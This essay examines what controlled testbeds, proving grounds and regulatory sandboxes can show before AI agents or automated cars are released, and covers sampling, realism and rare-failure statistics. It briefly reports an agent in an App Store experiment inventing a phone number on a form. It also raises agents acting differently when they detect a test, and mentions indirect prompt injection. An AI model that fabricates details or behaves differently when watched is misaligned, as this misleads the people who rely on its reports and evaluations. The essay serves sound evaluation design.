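# Controlled testbeds for AI agents before open deployment

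## What a controlled testbed is and what its results are meant to show

A controlled testbed is a bounded setting for trying a risky system before releasing it into the open world. Engineers test automated cars on closed tracks before taking them onto public roads, and financial regulators let firms offer an untried product to a few customers before offering it to everyone. Developers and regulators now want something similar for AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by acting through tools, accounts or machines, so it can move money or delete files by mistake, whereas a chatbot's mistakes mostly produce bad text.

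Suppose a firm wants an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads incoming invoices, matches each one to an order, enters it in the ledger and sends the payment. Before the agent gets access to the firm's money, its developers test it in a mock company with invented suppliers, a copy of the accounting software and a simulated bank that moves no money. They feed it several hundred invoices, including duplicates, wrong totals and a few from a fraudster posing as a known supplier. The agent pays every invoice it should pay and holds back the rest. The firm's finance director must then decide whether to give it access to the real accounts.

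She has learned something only about the mock company. Real suppliers send blurred scans, change banks for legitimate reasons and argue about old bills, and money that leaves a real account may not come back. To base a decision on the test record, she has to assume several things that it does not establish. Vehicle test tracks and financial trials depend on the same assumptions, and there is a longer history of those assumptions proving right or wrong in these fields.

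### Proving grounds and two kinds of sandbox

In the broad sense, a testbed is any setting where people try a system before open use, with limits on what it can affect and a record of what it does. This includes the mock company and settings that look nothing like it.

A proving ground is a closed physical site, such as a test track, for testing machines under staged conditions. The University of Michigan opened one for automated vehicles in July 2015. Mcity (2015) announced it as the world's first controlled environment specifically for connected and automated vehicles, with 32 acres of simulated city and suburb built for about $10 million. It had intersections, traffic signals, building facades and construction obstacles, as well as faded lane markings and graffiti on the road signs, since a car might encounter both on a real street. Researchers could repeat the same test under conditions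 they chose before any vehicle went onto public roads. The university used the track alongside tests on public roads, where it was already running nearly 3,000 connected vehicles and planned to expand to 9,000 across the Ann Arbor area.

A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement under which a firm tries a product with real customers, on limited terms, while a regulator supervises. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, describes it as a supervised space for testing products in real-world conditions before they go on the market. The financial version goes back to the 2015 report *Regulatory sandbox*, in which a British financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), proposed a "safe space" for new products. The FCA first opened the scheme for applications in June 2016, according to its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report*.

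One example in the 2015 proposal resembles the invoice agent. A firm with an automated investment adviser would offer it to a limited number of consumers, and human advisers would review each piece of advice before any transaction went through. The firm would see how people used the service and how the algorithm compared with human judgement, and the reviews would keep bad advice from costing anyone money.

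Under a European Commission staff document published in July 2023, a regulatory sandbox must involve a regulator, but an exemption from the law is optional. The FCA still requires firms to hold whatever authorisation their activity needs, although it can restrict that authorisation to the test.

A technical sandbox is an isolated computing environment that restricts what a program can access. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a controlled environment that keeps potentially malicious software from accessing any system resources except those it is authorised to use. Developers can set up a technical sandbox without telling a regulator. The mock company would presumably run inside one.

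People often confuse the legal arrangement with the computing environment, partly because the FCA calls both a sandbox. Its *Regulatory Sandbox* lets firms test a product live with a limited number of real consumers, for a limited time and usually on a small scale. Its *Supercharged Sandbox* gives firms a secure cloud environment with computing power, AI tools and synthetic data. The second cohort of the Supercharged Sandbox, which runs from July to December 2026, includes work on payments that AI agents initiate. The developer of an invoice agent could therefore truthfully say that it had been through an FCA sandbox, and a customer would not know whether it had ever handled a real person's money. The FCA warns that taking part in the Supercharged Sandbox does not imply approval or endorsement.

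The word "sandbox" has had this double meaning since the scheme began. The 2015 report also proposed a "virtual sandbox", where firms could try products on data sets without entering the market. Both meanings have since spread with the word. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* cites a 2025 count of more than 60 sandboxes worldwide for data, AI or other technology, 31 of them national schemes with a focus on AI innovation. Its examples include a programme in Singapore that assembles technical tests for generative AI, where a good result would give some evidence of how a model performs. Another programme, in Utah, grants firms up to two years of relief from state rules, and a place in it shows that the state has agreed to a pilot.

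### From a test result to a decision to release

Whatever form a testbed takes, anyone who relies on its results to release a system relies on an argument with at least five premises.

1. The system tested is the system released. If the developer swaps in a newer model after the test, the results describe a product that nobody will use.
2. The test conditions resemble use in the ways that matter. If every mock supplier sends a tidy, typed invoice, the agent may succeed by a method that breaks on the first blurred scan.
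3. The testers observed enough. A mistake that happens once in ten thousand invoices will probably not show up in several hundred, and the record will look clean anyway.
4. The system did not behave differently because it was under test. Otherwise the record shows how the agent acts when it takes its surroundings for a test, which may be a poor guide to how it acts the rest of the time.
5. The testers detected the failures that occurred. If they missed some, wrong payments sit in the record as successes.

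The conclusion is that the system will behave about as well in open use as it did in the test. A false premise does not make that conclusion false. The agent might do well with the real accounts even if the mock company was a poor copy, and an unusually harsh test could make a good agent look worse than it is. But if a premise is false, the finance director loses her reason for believing the conclusion.

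The first premise is easier to violate than it seems, because "the system" includes the agent's instructions, tools, permissions and any people who check its work, as well as the model. In the FCA's investment example, the trial would measure the algorithm together with the human advisers who reviewed its output, so a firm that dropped the advisers at launch would be releasing a system it had not tested. The same would be true if a bookkeeper checked an invoice agent's work during the trial but not after launch.

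The fifth premise requires an independent way of knowing what happened. If the testers check the agent's payments against the agent's own summary, they measure only whether the agent is consistent with itself. To check whether it paid correctly, they need the mock bank's records and a list of correct payments prepared beforehand.

Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, set out the same inference more formally. They use "AI sandbox" for roughly what a testbed is in the broad sense, and they describe one as a tuple,

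S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R).

U is the system under test, E is the environment around it, and B is the boundary. C is the range of conditions that the testers can vary, M is the monitoring, and I is the means of intervening. A is the preserved record, and R is the risk that remains. In the mock company, E would be the invented suppliers and the copied ledger, B would be the absence of any route to a real bank, and I would be a switch that freezes the agent. R would have to include the risk from every kind of invoice that the testers didn't think to write.

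The authors then separate two claims that people tend to run together. The first, P, is a property that the system showed in the scenarios the testers actually ran, which are usually a small part of everything in C. The second, D, is the claim about deployment. P supports D only as far as a set of assumptions, Λ, allows. They sort these into six groups:

- Fidelity: which features of the real setting the test reproduced.
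- Coverage: which events and which attackers the testers included.
- Observability: what the monitors could not see.
- Containment: how much harm the test itself could do.
- Transfer: why the results should carry over to the intended setting.
- Governance: who may review the record and how it enters the decision.

Fidelity and transfer together make up the second premise. Coverage relates to the third premise and observability to the fifth. Containment and governance concern whether the test was safe to run and whether anyone used its results properly. None of the six groups specifically covers the first or fourth premise, though Singh and colleagues partly address the first elsewhere by asking testers to preserve the exact version of the system with the results. For AI agents, it seems better to state both premises explicitly, because developers can replace the model behind an agent without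 changing anything the customer sees, and an agent that reads everything in its environment may notice clues that the environment is fake.

These premises are separate, so effort spent on one does little to support the others. Ten times as many mock invoices would strengthen the third premise but not the second. Singh and colleagues similarly note that, in their own framework, running more scenarios cannot make up for a kind of attack that the testers left out.

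### What each kind of environment can support

Test environments differ in which of these premises they help support. Singh and colleagues compare them by the boundary each imposes and the evidence each yields. They use "testbed" more narrowly than above, to mean a configured set of equipment and software for running experiments.

| Environment | What it can support | What it cannot show alone | A version for the invoice agent |
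|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: fixed tasks, data and scoring | Comparison of systems on a narrow property | Safety in deployment, or behaviour outside the fixed tasks | A file of old invoices with the correct decision for each |
| Simulator: an artificial world that responds to the system | Cheap, low-risk exploration with repeatable variation | Validity in the real world, without calibration and evidence of transfer | Invented suppliers who answer the agent's emails |
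| Testbed (narrow sense): configured experimental infrastructure | Repeatable experiments on stated equipment and software | Anything beyond the software, workload and timing tested | The firm's own accounting package on a test server |
| Digital twin: a virtual copy that data flows link to a real asset | Observation and replay of real operations | Safety in deployment; the link can also give attackers a way in | A copy of the ledger that updates with each day's real transactions |
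| Regulatory sandbox: a supervised legal framework for limited trials | Learning by the regulator, supervised pilots, a documented process | Technical validation, or proof of compliance beyond what the law and evidence cover | Real payments for a few consenting customers |

In a simulator, unlike in a benchmark, the agent's actions affect what happens next. When an agent processes a file of old invoices, its answer to one has no effect on the next. In a simulator, it can send a supplier a confused email, get a confused reply and make matters worse over twenty steps. However, somebody has to write the simulated suppliers, and the agent's success depends partly on the quality of that work.

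The regulatory sandbox has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Its customers are real, which helps a great deal with the second premise. But a trial with few customers and a short deadline yields few observations, and a regulator's supervision does not by itself produce a log of what the software did. The European Commission document says testbeds are best suited to producing technical evidence, while regulatory sandboxes suit "techno-legal" evidence, such as how a rule applies to a new product or what happens if the regulator modifies it. It also places regulatory sandboxes late in development, at levels 7 to 9 on a nine-level scale of technological maturity, while testbeds can start at level 4. If an invoice agent went straight into a regulatory sandbox, real customers would encounter faults that a test in a mock company could have found.

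None of these environments replaces the others. Singh and colleagues describe a sequence in which each stage removes one artificial assumption and introduces a new danger. Simulation gives the system's actions consequences but introduces errors in the model of the world. Connecting the software that will go into service exposes faults in how the parts fit together, but it may also open a path to a live network. A supervised field trial tests the system in real conditions, where it could cause real harm. Later stages also do not reveal everything that earlier ones could have. If an unlogged timing fault in the software causes a failure in the field, investigators cannot tell from the trial what went wrong.

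One of their worked examples closely resembles the finance director's problem. An agent scores well in WebArena, a set of self-hosted web applications, and in ToolSandbox, which tests how agents use software tools whose state changes as they act. Someone then infers that the agent can safely operate real accounts. If the testers keep complete records and fix the task versions, the evidence can be strong on observability and reproducibility. If they leave out irreversible actions and indirect prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads, the evidence on those points is weak. Evidence that permission controls would restrain an agent with authority over real accounts is absent. Under their rule that a claim can be no stronger than its weakest necessary support, the claim that the agent can safely operate real accounts is also graded "absent". The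 evidence still supports the claim that the agent completes tasks with the authority it had in the test.

Singh and colleagues assigned these grades by judgement, for a configuration they described, and ran no new experiments. Someone else might grade a particular test more generously. But a fake bank with no spending limits cannot show whether a real bank's limits work, and adding more invoices to the mock company would not change that. The finance director could instead ask for a small, separate test in which the developers tell the agent to exceed its limit on an account holding a few pounds and check whether the bank refuses the payment.

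## Realism: what a proving ground has to copy and what it can leave out

The builders of a testbed have to decide which features of real use it must copy. Realism here means how closely a testbed reproduces the features of the open world that change a system's behaviour or the consequences of that behaviour. A lifelike appearance may or may not add to realism in this sense. At Mcity, the Michigan test track, a building facade affects a test of an automated car if it blocks the view of a side street, but it doesn't need a convincing front door.

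The soft dummies that stand in for people on test tracks are a good example. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Mcity in which a child-sized dummy crossed the road away from any crosswalk, in front of a Tesla Model 3 running the company's Full Self-Driving software. The dummy rode on a motorised platform low enough for a car to drive over. Precise satellite positioning on the car and the platform let the testers time each crossing to the car's approach. The Tesla passed all five cases, and five more in which a dummy car turned left across its path.

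A foam dummy like this is adequate for a claim about braking, because the sensors only have to detect a child-sized object in the car's path and the car has to stop in time. It is not adequate for a claim about predicting what people will do. A careful driver slows down when a child at the kerb glances at the car, hesitates, or turns back for a ball, but the dummy has no intentions and gives no such cues.

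A testbed can sometimes leave out the pedestrian's appearance. Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and bypassed its perception software by giving it the exact position of every road user. It hit no pedestrians in 150 runs at a crosswalk, but away from crosswalks it hit the pedestrian in 79% of runs. Photorealistic pedestrians would have added nothing to this test, because the fault lay in what the software did with information it already had.

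In other cases, the agent fails because of how something looks. An Uber self-driving prototype killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in March 2018. According to the investigators' preliminary findings, as recounted in *Mcity ABC Test* (Peng, 2019), the sensors detected her six seconds before the impact, but the software classed her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. It decided to brake only 1.3 seconds before hitting her. A dummy designed to be recognisable as a pedestrian would probably not have exposed that problem, however precisely the testers timed its crossing.

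A clean track also leaves out causes of failure that its designers would never think to build. IEEE Spectrum's *Self-Driving Cars Learn About Road Hazards Through Augmented Reality* describes a tree's shadow that confuses a car's sensors and a manhole cover whose radar reflection looks like a truck. At real road works, old lane markings may still show beneath the new ones, and a worker may wave cars through a red light. Steering past a neat row of cones on a track doesn't show that a car can handle these conditions.

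### Mcity's list of situations

A track's coverage depends mostly on which situations its operators choose to stage. Peng's white paper proposed a list of situations for Mcity, as part of a test that automated vehicles would take on a closed course before going onto public roads. The "ABC" in the test's name stands for accelerated evaluation, behaviour competence and corner cases. Accelerated evaluation concentrates on the riskier versions of common encounters.

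Mcity's researchers and member companies compiled 50 scenarios for testing behaviour competence after reviewing existing lists, including those of Waymo and several Chinese authorities. They then prioritised 35 that corresponded to major kinds of crash and that the Mcity track could accommodate. The 15 they set aside included animals, motorcyclists, police officers directing traffic and unexpected manoeuvres by other vehicles. Of the 35, they judged 16 to be enough for low-speed shuttles that follow a fixed path, like the ones Mcity was running on campus. None of the 16 involves cones, road closures or work zones.

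These cuts seem reasonable for a slow shuttle on a route its operators know well. But passing all 16 would not show how the shuttle would respond to a trench dug across its route overnight. Some of the 15 scenarios were presumably cut because they did not suit the site, and those may still be common on the road.

Peng also wanted the details of each scenario to vary. If a test always uses the same speed and distance, developers can tune a vehicle to those values, and a pass is weak evidence of how it handles others. Under the ABC Test, a vehicle might face 30 cases of another car cutting in, with speeds and gaps drawn at random within set limits. Every vehicle would get the same numbers of hard and easy cases to keep the scores comparable.

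Corner cases are tests at the limits of the conditions a vehicle is built for. One might combine the vehicle's top speed with the most obstructed view and a pedestrian running as fast as possible. Another might target a known weakness, such as a black car on a dark night for a vehicle that relies on cameras. Few companies disclose what their systems find hardest, and the only public list Peng knew of was Waymo's. It included joggers zigzagging across the street and motorcycles riding between lanes. Some of its cases would have required real people as targets.

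No existing test facility could provide controlled weather for a large number of scenarios, so Peng suggested running the scenarios by day and by night and testing the cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that maps its surroundings with laser light) in rain and snow. If testers run the scenarios and the weather tests separately, they will miss any failure that happens only during a difficult left turn in heavy rain.

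Mcity's newer method relies much more on simulation and tries to go beyond lists of known situations. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), by the same researchers, distinguishes a scenario, a single staged encounter, from an environment, an area of simulated traffic where encounters arise without being staged. The method uses scenarios to check known situations, as a driving test does, and environments to find failures that nobody listed. Autoware passed only 6 of the 14 competencies in the scenario test. The 14 competencies cover the crash types that account for 63.3% of reported crashes in the surrounding county.

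The continuous traffic then exposed a fault that the scenario test would probably have missed. When another car merged at one particular position relative to the Autoware vehicle at a small roundabout, Autoware replanned its path, ran into an error and got stuck. Most merging cars did not trigger this, so a tester could have repeated a scripted merge many times without seeing the fault. The researchers reported it and Autoware's developers fixed it.

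An environment like this is only useful if the simulated drivers behave enough like real ones. Liu and colleagues checked this by comparing crashes. Their simulated human traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan records, and the mix of crash types was close to that of Ann Arbor. I think this is better evidence of realism than any amount of graphical detail, because crashes are what the test is about. But it only checks averages, and the researchers had no real data on traffic density, speeds or waits at lights to compare with the simulation. They also say that reproducing human driving over long periods remains a significant challenge.

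### Virtual traffic on a real track

A track and a simulation can also run together. The University of Michigan's *AR improves driverless vehicle testing at Mcity* (2018) includes an image of a virtual train passing through a rail crossing at Mcity while real and simulated vehicles react to it. Staging this test with a real train would be risky. The system synchronizes the simulated traffic with the real track, including its traffic signals, and broadcasts the virtual vehicles' positions to the real car. The virtual vehicles also respond to the real car.

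Liu and colleagues used this set-up to drive a real Lincoln fitted with Autoware through simulated traffic. In one run, a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln slowed down but still hit it in the simulation. The tyres, brakes, steering and delays between command and response were all real. But the researchers again bypassed perception by giving the software the true positions of the other vehicles, so shadows and stray reflections could not cause errors. The tests therefore covered Autoware's decisions and how the car carried them out, but not whether the software would have detected the other car. The platform can also add virtual cars to the camera images sent to the vehicle, which would test more of the system if the images are good enough.

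### A track study that weights its scenarios

Some staged situations matter more than others, and a car that does well in ten rare ones may do badly in the one that causes most of the injuries. Di Lillo, Triscari and colleagues at the insurer Swiss Re and Stanford University tried to correct for this in *Performance assessment of ADAS in a representative subset of critical traffic situations* (2024). Over eight months, an accredited proving ground in Germany tested automatic emergency braking on twelve cars already on sale and one prototype that relied only on lidar.

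The researchers drew scenarios from Swiss Re's accident databases and chose among them by frequency and severity. The full protocol had 30 collision scenarios and 224 possible tests. For each scenario *s*, they estimated how far the braking system of vehicle *x* reduced the probability of a collision:

score(x | s) = 1 − P(collision | x, s) / P(collision | no system, s).

They then multiplied each score by a weight W[s], which reflects how common the scenario is in real accident statistics, and added up the results. Suppose a car prevents 80% of collisions in one scenario and 10% in another. The same car scores 0.59 with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, but 0.31 if the weights are swapped.

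The real data showed a similar effect when the same track results were weighted first by European accident statistics and then by American ones. In scenarios involving pedestrians and cyclists, a car labelled ID 9 ranked second of thirteen with the European weights and eighth with the American ones, while ID 4 went from eighth to second. So a proving ground can reproduce every scenario faithfully and still produce the wrong ranking for a particular country.

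The prototype came first under both sets of weights. In Europe, the researchers expected it to prevent about 27% more collisions than its nearest rival, and in the United States about 20% more. These figures average its leads in the car-to-car group and the pedestrian-and-cyclist group. It was also the only vehicle to score above zero on pallets and tyres lying in the road. Di Lillo and colleagues say the other cars failed because rating bodies such as Euro NCAP do not test for such objects. If they are right, leaving a hazard out of a proving ground can make the results less accurate and may also lead manufacturers not to design for it.

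The study also attached a number to the realism of its scenarios. The method comes from Dyro, Foutter and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Extreme Behavior Generation for Improved AV Testing*. They start with a neural network that has learned from large amounts of driving data to predict where vehicles will go next. To make it predict something else, such as a car swinging too wide on a turn and hitting oncoming traffic, they have to shift its parameters by some amount Δθ. The shift makes the network a worse fit to real driving, by roughly

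½ Δθᵀ H Δθ,

where H records how quickly the fit worsens in each direction. If a small shift is enough to produce the manoeuvre, it counts as realistic. The track scenarios had an average score of about 0.0024, and the researchers treat values above roughly 0.01 as largely unrealistic.

This measures whether the vehicles and people moved plausibly. It uses their paths as seen from above, so a foam child and a real child who followed the same path would get the same score. It also depends on the training data, so a rare but real situation, such as a badly laid-out work zone, could be scored as unrealistic. Di Lillo and colleagues checked a small sample by human judgement and say the measure needs much more validation.

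There are other reasons to be careful with the prototype's result. Luminar, a lidar company, funded the study, though it had no part in the design, analysis or writing. The study anonymises the vehicles, but Reinsurance News' *Swiss Re completes milestone in safety performance assessment* reports that Swiss Re had run its protocol on a vehicle fitted with Luminar's lidar and software. The testers ran each setting once. In about 43% of tests, a professional driver swerved to avoid an imminent high-speed crash, so the researchers calculated the impact speed from the car's motion up to that point.

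The lack of a test for false alarms worries me more than any of these. Every scenario on the track required braking, so a system that braked far too readily would have scored well. On a motorway, that system could cause crashes. The researchers acknowledge this and warn that engineers may not yet have tuned the prototype for ordinary driving. Measuring false alarms would have required copying the long, uneventful stretches of driving in which the system should not brake.

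### From the track to rural Ohio

The Ohio Department of Transportation used a closed track to find out where a prototype vehicle should not drive. The vehicle had Level 3 automation, which means that it drives itself in limited conditions while a person stays ready to take over. *Closed Track Testing To Assess Prototype Level-3 Autonomous Vehicle Readiness* (Rampilla, Freistuhler and colleagues, 2024) describes tests with soft targets and robotic platforms before the vehicle went onto public roads. The researchers tested its functions separately, including localisation, route planning, collision avoidance, car-following and handling different types of intersection. They turned the limits they found into rules for when operators should engage the automation and when they should switch it off.

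A track seems to me a good place to look for failures, because a negative result needs less realism than a positive one. If a prototype cannot stop for a slow, clearly visible dummy in dry weather, there is little reason to expect better on a wet road with a real person. Success with the dummy is much weaker evidence that the prototype would stop for the person. The Ohio Rural ADS Project's *Ohio Rural Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Project Final Evaluation Report* (2024) reports that three vehicles drove 3,822 miles on public routes, 68.3% of them in automated mode, without a safety incident. But the automation disengaged often, especially around other traffic and pedestrians in small towns. Drivers in the countryside often exceeded the speed limit, while traffic in town sometimes moved more slowly than the automation's target speed. The project also recommended changing its digital maps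 to better reflect road conditions and speed limits.

The tracks in these cases worked well for situations that testers could specify beforehand. Testers could send a dummy child in front of a car, measure the gap precisely, and repeat the test with a different car the next day. The tracks did much worse with unscripted human behavior and with situations nobody had specified. Staging each encounter also takes time, and a proving ground cannot easily supply months of ordinary use. A presentation from an Ohio proving ground, published by Ohio ITE, similarly describes closed tracks as limited in "scenarios, weather conditions, actors, and time".

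### Which features matter for AI agents

AI agents mostly encounter the world as files, messages, web pages and accounts, so a testbed for them needs little simulated scenery. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that an environment's openness depends on what actions in it can affect. Testers may be able to reset a simulator containing a huge generated landscape, while one short command to a bank's software may move real money. For the agent that pays a firm's suppliers, a mock accounting package could look exactly like the real one but omit most of what makes the job difficult.

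One way to find out what makes such a job difficult is to have an agent try a similar one in the real world. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue for giving agents a few long, messy tasks of this kind and reading the records of what they did. They say fixed benchmarks can overstate agents' abilities, because developers can train for any task specified precisely enough to grade automatically. Benchmarks can also understate those abilities when a CAPTCHA or a badly designed button causes an agent to fail.

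Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6, which is no longer Anthropic's newest model. It wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later. Humans had to step in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a software crash.

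The one avoidable intervention came when the agent could not find login details it had already received. It also invented a phone number for Apple's review form, although it had asked for help with the login. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing. The exercise cost about $1,000. Writing and submitting the app cost $25, and checking whether Apple had replied accounted for almost all the rest. Partway through the wait, the agent reorganised its work without being asked, and its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3.

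A coding benchmark that checked whether the app worked would have recorded none of this except possibly the broken switch. The problems came from features that benchmarks tend to leave out, and the same features would affect the invoice agent:

- *Persistent state and long tasks.* The agent lost track of its login details over a task that lasted days. An invoice agent that records a payment wrongly in March may pay the same bill again in June, but not if the testers reset the ledger after every invoice.
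- *Delays and money.* An agent that waits for a slow reply may spend heavily on checking for it. It may also conclude that a payment failed and send it again.
- *Real counterparties.* Apple's reviewers let through a made-up phone number and a faulty app. Suppliers might be just as lax, or they might argue, and developers who write the suppliers' replies themselves will tend to write the replies they expect.

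Hostile inputs and irreversible consequences would also matter for the invoice agent, and the App Store test did little to examine either. The researchers report no hostile inputs, whereas a payments agent will attract fraudsters. A fixed set of fraudulent invoices is a poor substitute for a fraudster, who can read the agent's questions and write a better lie. The test also had few irreversible consequences, since the researchers kept the agent in a virtual machine and Apple's rules required a person to approve the final release. A mock bank can copy the risk that money sent to a criminal may not be recovered, as long as the testers don't restore the balance and let the agent carry on.

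The experiment provides only limited evidence about agents. It was a single run, and because Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objection, it didn't show how the agent would handle a rejection. The researchers told the agent that it was being evaluated and that they would count avoidable requests for help, and they say this may have encouraged it to invent the phone number. They also concede that open-world evaluations are hard to reproduce and can't cleanly rank agents.

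These limits matter less if such tests are used to find out what a testbed should contain. Once an agent has been seen spending most of its budget waiting for a reply, any developer can build a ten-day wait into a mock company and run the test a hundred times. A form that requires a phone number the agent doesn't have is even easier to copy.

### How much realism is enough

Someone could object that these requirements are impossible to meet, because no testbed can contain every supplier, fraudster and software fault that an agent will meet. A critic could therefore always dismiss a result by pointing to some difference between the test and the world.

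The best reply is that a test needs realism only relative to a stated claim. Kapoor and colleagues' first recommendation is that evaluators state what capability they are measuring and what follows from a successful run. Once the claim is specific, a difference between the test and the world counts against the result only if it could make the claim false. For the invoice agent, this might work as follows:

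| Claim | What the test must reproduce | What can stay artificial |
|---|---|---|
| The agent matches invoices to orders correctly | The firm's real range of documents, including bad scans and disputed bills | The bank, the money and the suppliers |
| It does not pay twice when the bank is slow | The bank's delays and error messages, and a ledger that persists for weeks | The suppliers' emails |
| It resists a fraudster who claims to have changed banks | An attacker who adapts, and a history of real-looking correspondence | The money |
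| The bank blocks payments over the agent's limit | The bank's actual control, on an account with a small balance | The invoices and suppliers |

The first of these tests takes few resources to run, and the developers could repeat it thousands of times. None of the tests is close to fully realistic, but each could still give the finance director good reason to believe the claim in its row of the table. Together they would not show that the agent is safe to run the firm's payments, because that also depends on things nobody thought to include in the table.

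To decide what a test can leave out, testers need to know what causes failure, and sometimes they find out only afterwards. Nobody at Mcity would have listed the exact position of a merging car as something to copy. Continuous traffic exposed a fault that depended on that position because the traffic produced combinations no one had chosen. For an invoice agent, the closest equivalent is probably a period of work on the firm's real correspondence, with a person approving every payment before it leaves the account.

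## Rare failures: how much testing a safety claim needs

A realistic test can still be too short to catch rare failures. If the mock company's test had 300 invoices, an agent that makes a wrong payment once in 10,000 would have a 97% chance of finishing it without a mistake. If it did, the testers couldn't tell it apart from an agent that never makes a wrong payment, but they could work out how high the failure rate would have to be for a clean record to be surprising.

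### The rule of three

Call the agent's chance of failing on any one invoice p. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result on one invoice doesn't change the odds on the next, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers look for the value of p at which they would see a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

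p ≈ 3/n.

If an agent processes n invoices without a mistake, 3/n is a 95% upper limit on its failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean invoices, the limit is 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but a firm that pays 1,000 invoices a month could not rule out ten wrong payments a month. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean invoices. If the agent makes one mistake during testing, the limit becomes about 4.7/n, and the testers need about 47,000 invoices in total.

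*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) made the same point to surgeons who were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations. After 100 operations without a complication, a surgeon can rule out only complication rates above about 3%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that when a study reports no harm, readers should ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for it. The 3/n limit covers only failures they were able to detect.

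The derivation also assumes that the test invoices are a random sample of the invoices the firm will receive. This assumption and the independence assumption are both hard to satisfy in practice.

### How far a car would have to drive

The best-known use of this arithmetic concerns automated cars. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research organisation RAND, asked how many miles such cars would have to drive to prove themselves. If R is the probability of completing a mile without a failure and C is the desired level of confidence, the number of failure-free miles is

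n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

With C at 95%, this is the rule of three again. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the answer is about 3 divided by 0.0000000109, or 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock also worked out the distance for injuries and crashes, and for two harder claims:

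| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, after a test with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The measured rate is within 20% of a true rate at this level | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% better than human drivers' (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

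The 275 million miles is a minimum, and a car safer than human drivers would often fail the test, which requires driving that distance without causing a death. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would cause three deaths on average over that distance and have a 5% chance of causing none. A car with half the human death rate would pass about 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of it about 74% of the time. Developers who expect some deaths need a much longer test. The 8.8 billion miles in the second row is the distance over which a fleet would have 96 fatalities, the number needed for that precision.

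The robotaxi company Waymo counted 170.7 million miles without a human driver through December 2025, about 62% of the 275 million in the table's first row. But its cars were already carrying paying passengers, so this kind of evidence isn't available to someone deciding whether to release a car. Waymo presumably also changed its software many times over that distance, so the total covers a series of systems rather than a single one.

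Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test-driving alone and would need other methods. They expected some uncertainty to remain even with those methods.

### Accelerated evaluation

Most miles on the road reveal little about safety, because nothing happens that could cause a crash. The obvious remedy is to stage more of the dangerous moments. Carmakers already do something like this for rust, by driving cars through salt troughs instead of leaving them outside for ten years. Zhao and Peng (2017), in *From the Lab to the Street*, a white paper from Mcity, use that comparison to introduce accelerated evaluation, which works roughly like this:

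1. Researchers record a large amount of ordinary driving and pick out the encounters in which another driver's move could endanger the car.
2. They fit a probability distribution, f, to these encounters, so that f(x) describes how often encounter x occurs naturally.
3. They choose a second distribution, f*, that produces dangerous encounters more often.
4. They run n tests drawn from f* and record I(x) = 1 for a crash and I(x) = 0 otherwise.
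5. They multiply each result by its natural frequency divided by its test frequency, and take the average.

The estimate of the real crash rate is therefore

P̂ = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ) / f*(xᵢ).

Statisticians call this importance sampling. Suppose one lane change in 1,000 is a close cut-in and the rest are ordinary. The car crashes in 2% of close cut-ins and never otherwise, so its true crash rate is 0.001 × 0.02, or 1 in 50,000 lane changes. The testers, who don't know this rate, run 1,000 tests, make half of them close cut-ins, and see ten crashes. The raw crash rate is 1%, which is far too high. But each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is (10 × 0.002)/1,000 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000. To see ten crashes at natural frequencies, they would have needed about 500,000 lane changes.

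The weights can also make the estimate unreliable. If the car had crashed in one of the 500 ordinary lane changes, that crash would have had a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2, and the estimate would have risen a hundredfold. The method reduces the amount of testing needed when the testers know roughly which situations are dangerous. If they guess wrong, either a few heavily weighted, unexpected crashes dominate the estimate, or the tests miss those crashes and the estimate is too low.

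*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) used a computer to search for f*. The search started from 403,581 lane changes recorded by 98 instrumented cars, each described by the other car's speed, the gap and the time left before a collision. The computer simulated a batch of lane changes, shifted the distribution towards those that ended badly, and repeated this several times. The car under test was also simulated, with cruise control and emergency braking loosely modelled on a 2011 Volvo. Estimating its crash rate to within 20%, at 80% confidence, took about 4,000 simulated miles, compared with 47 million if lane changes had been simulated at their natural frequencies.

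Test miles can fall by a much larger factor than the number of tests. For conflicts, in which the cars come too close without necessarily touching, Zhao and colleagues needed 364 simulated lane changes instead of 5,900, a reduction by a factor of 16. They calculated that test miles fell by a factor of about 2,800, mostly because they left out the uneventful driving between risky lane changes.

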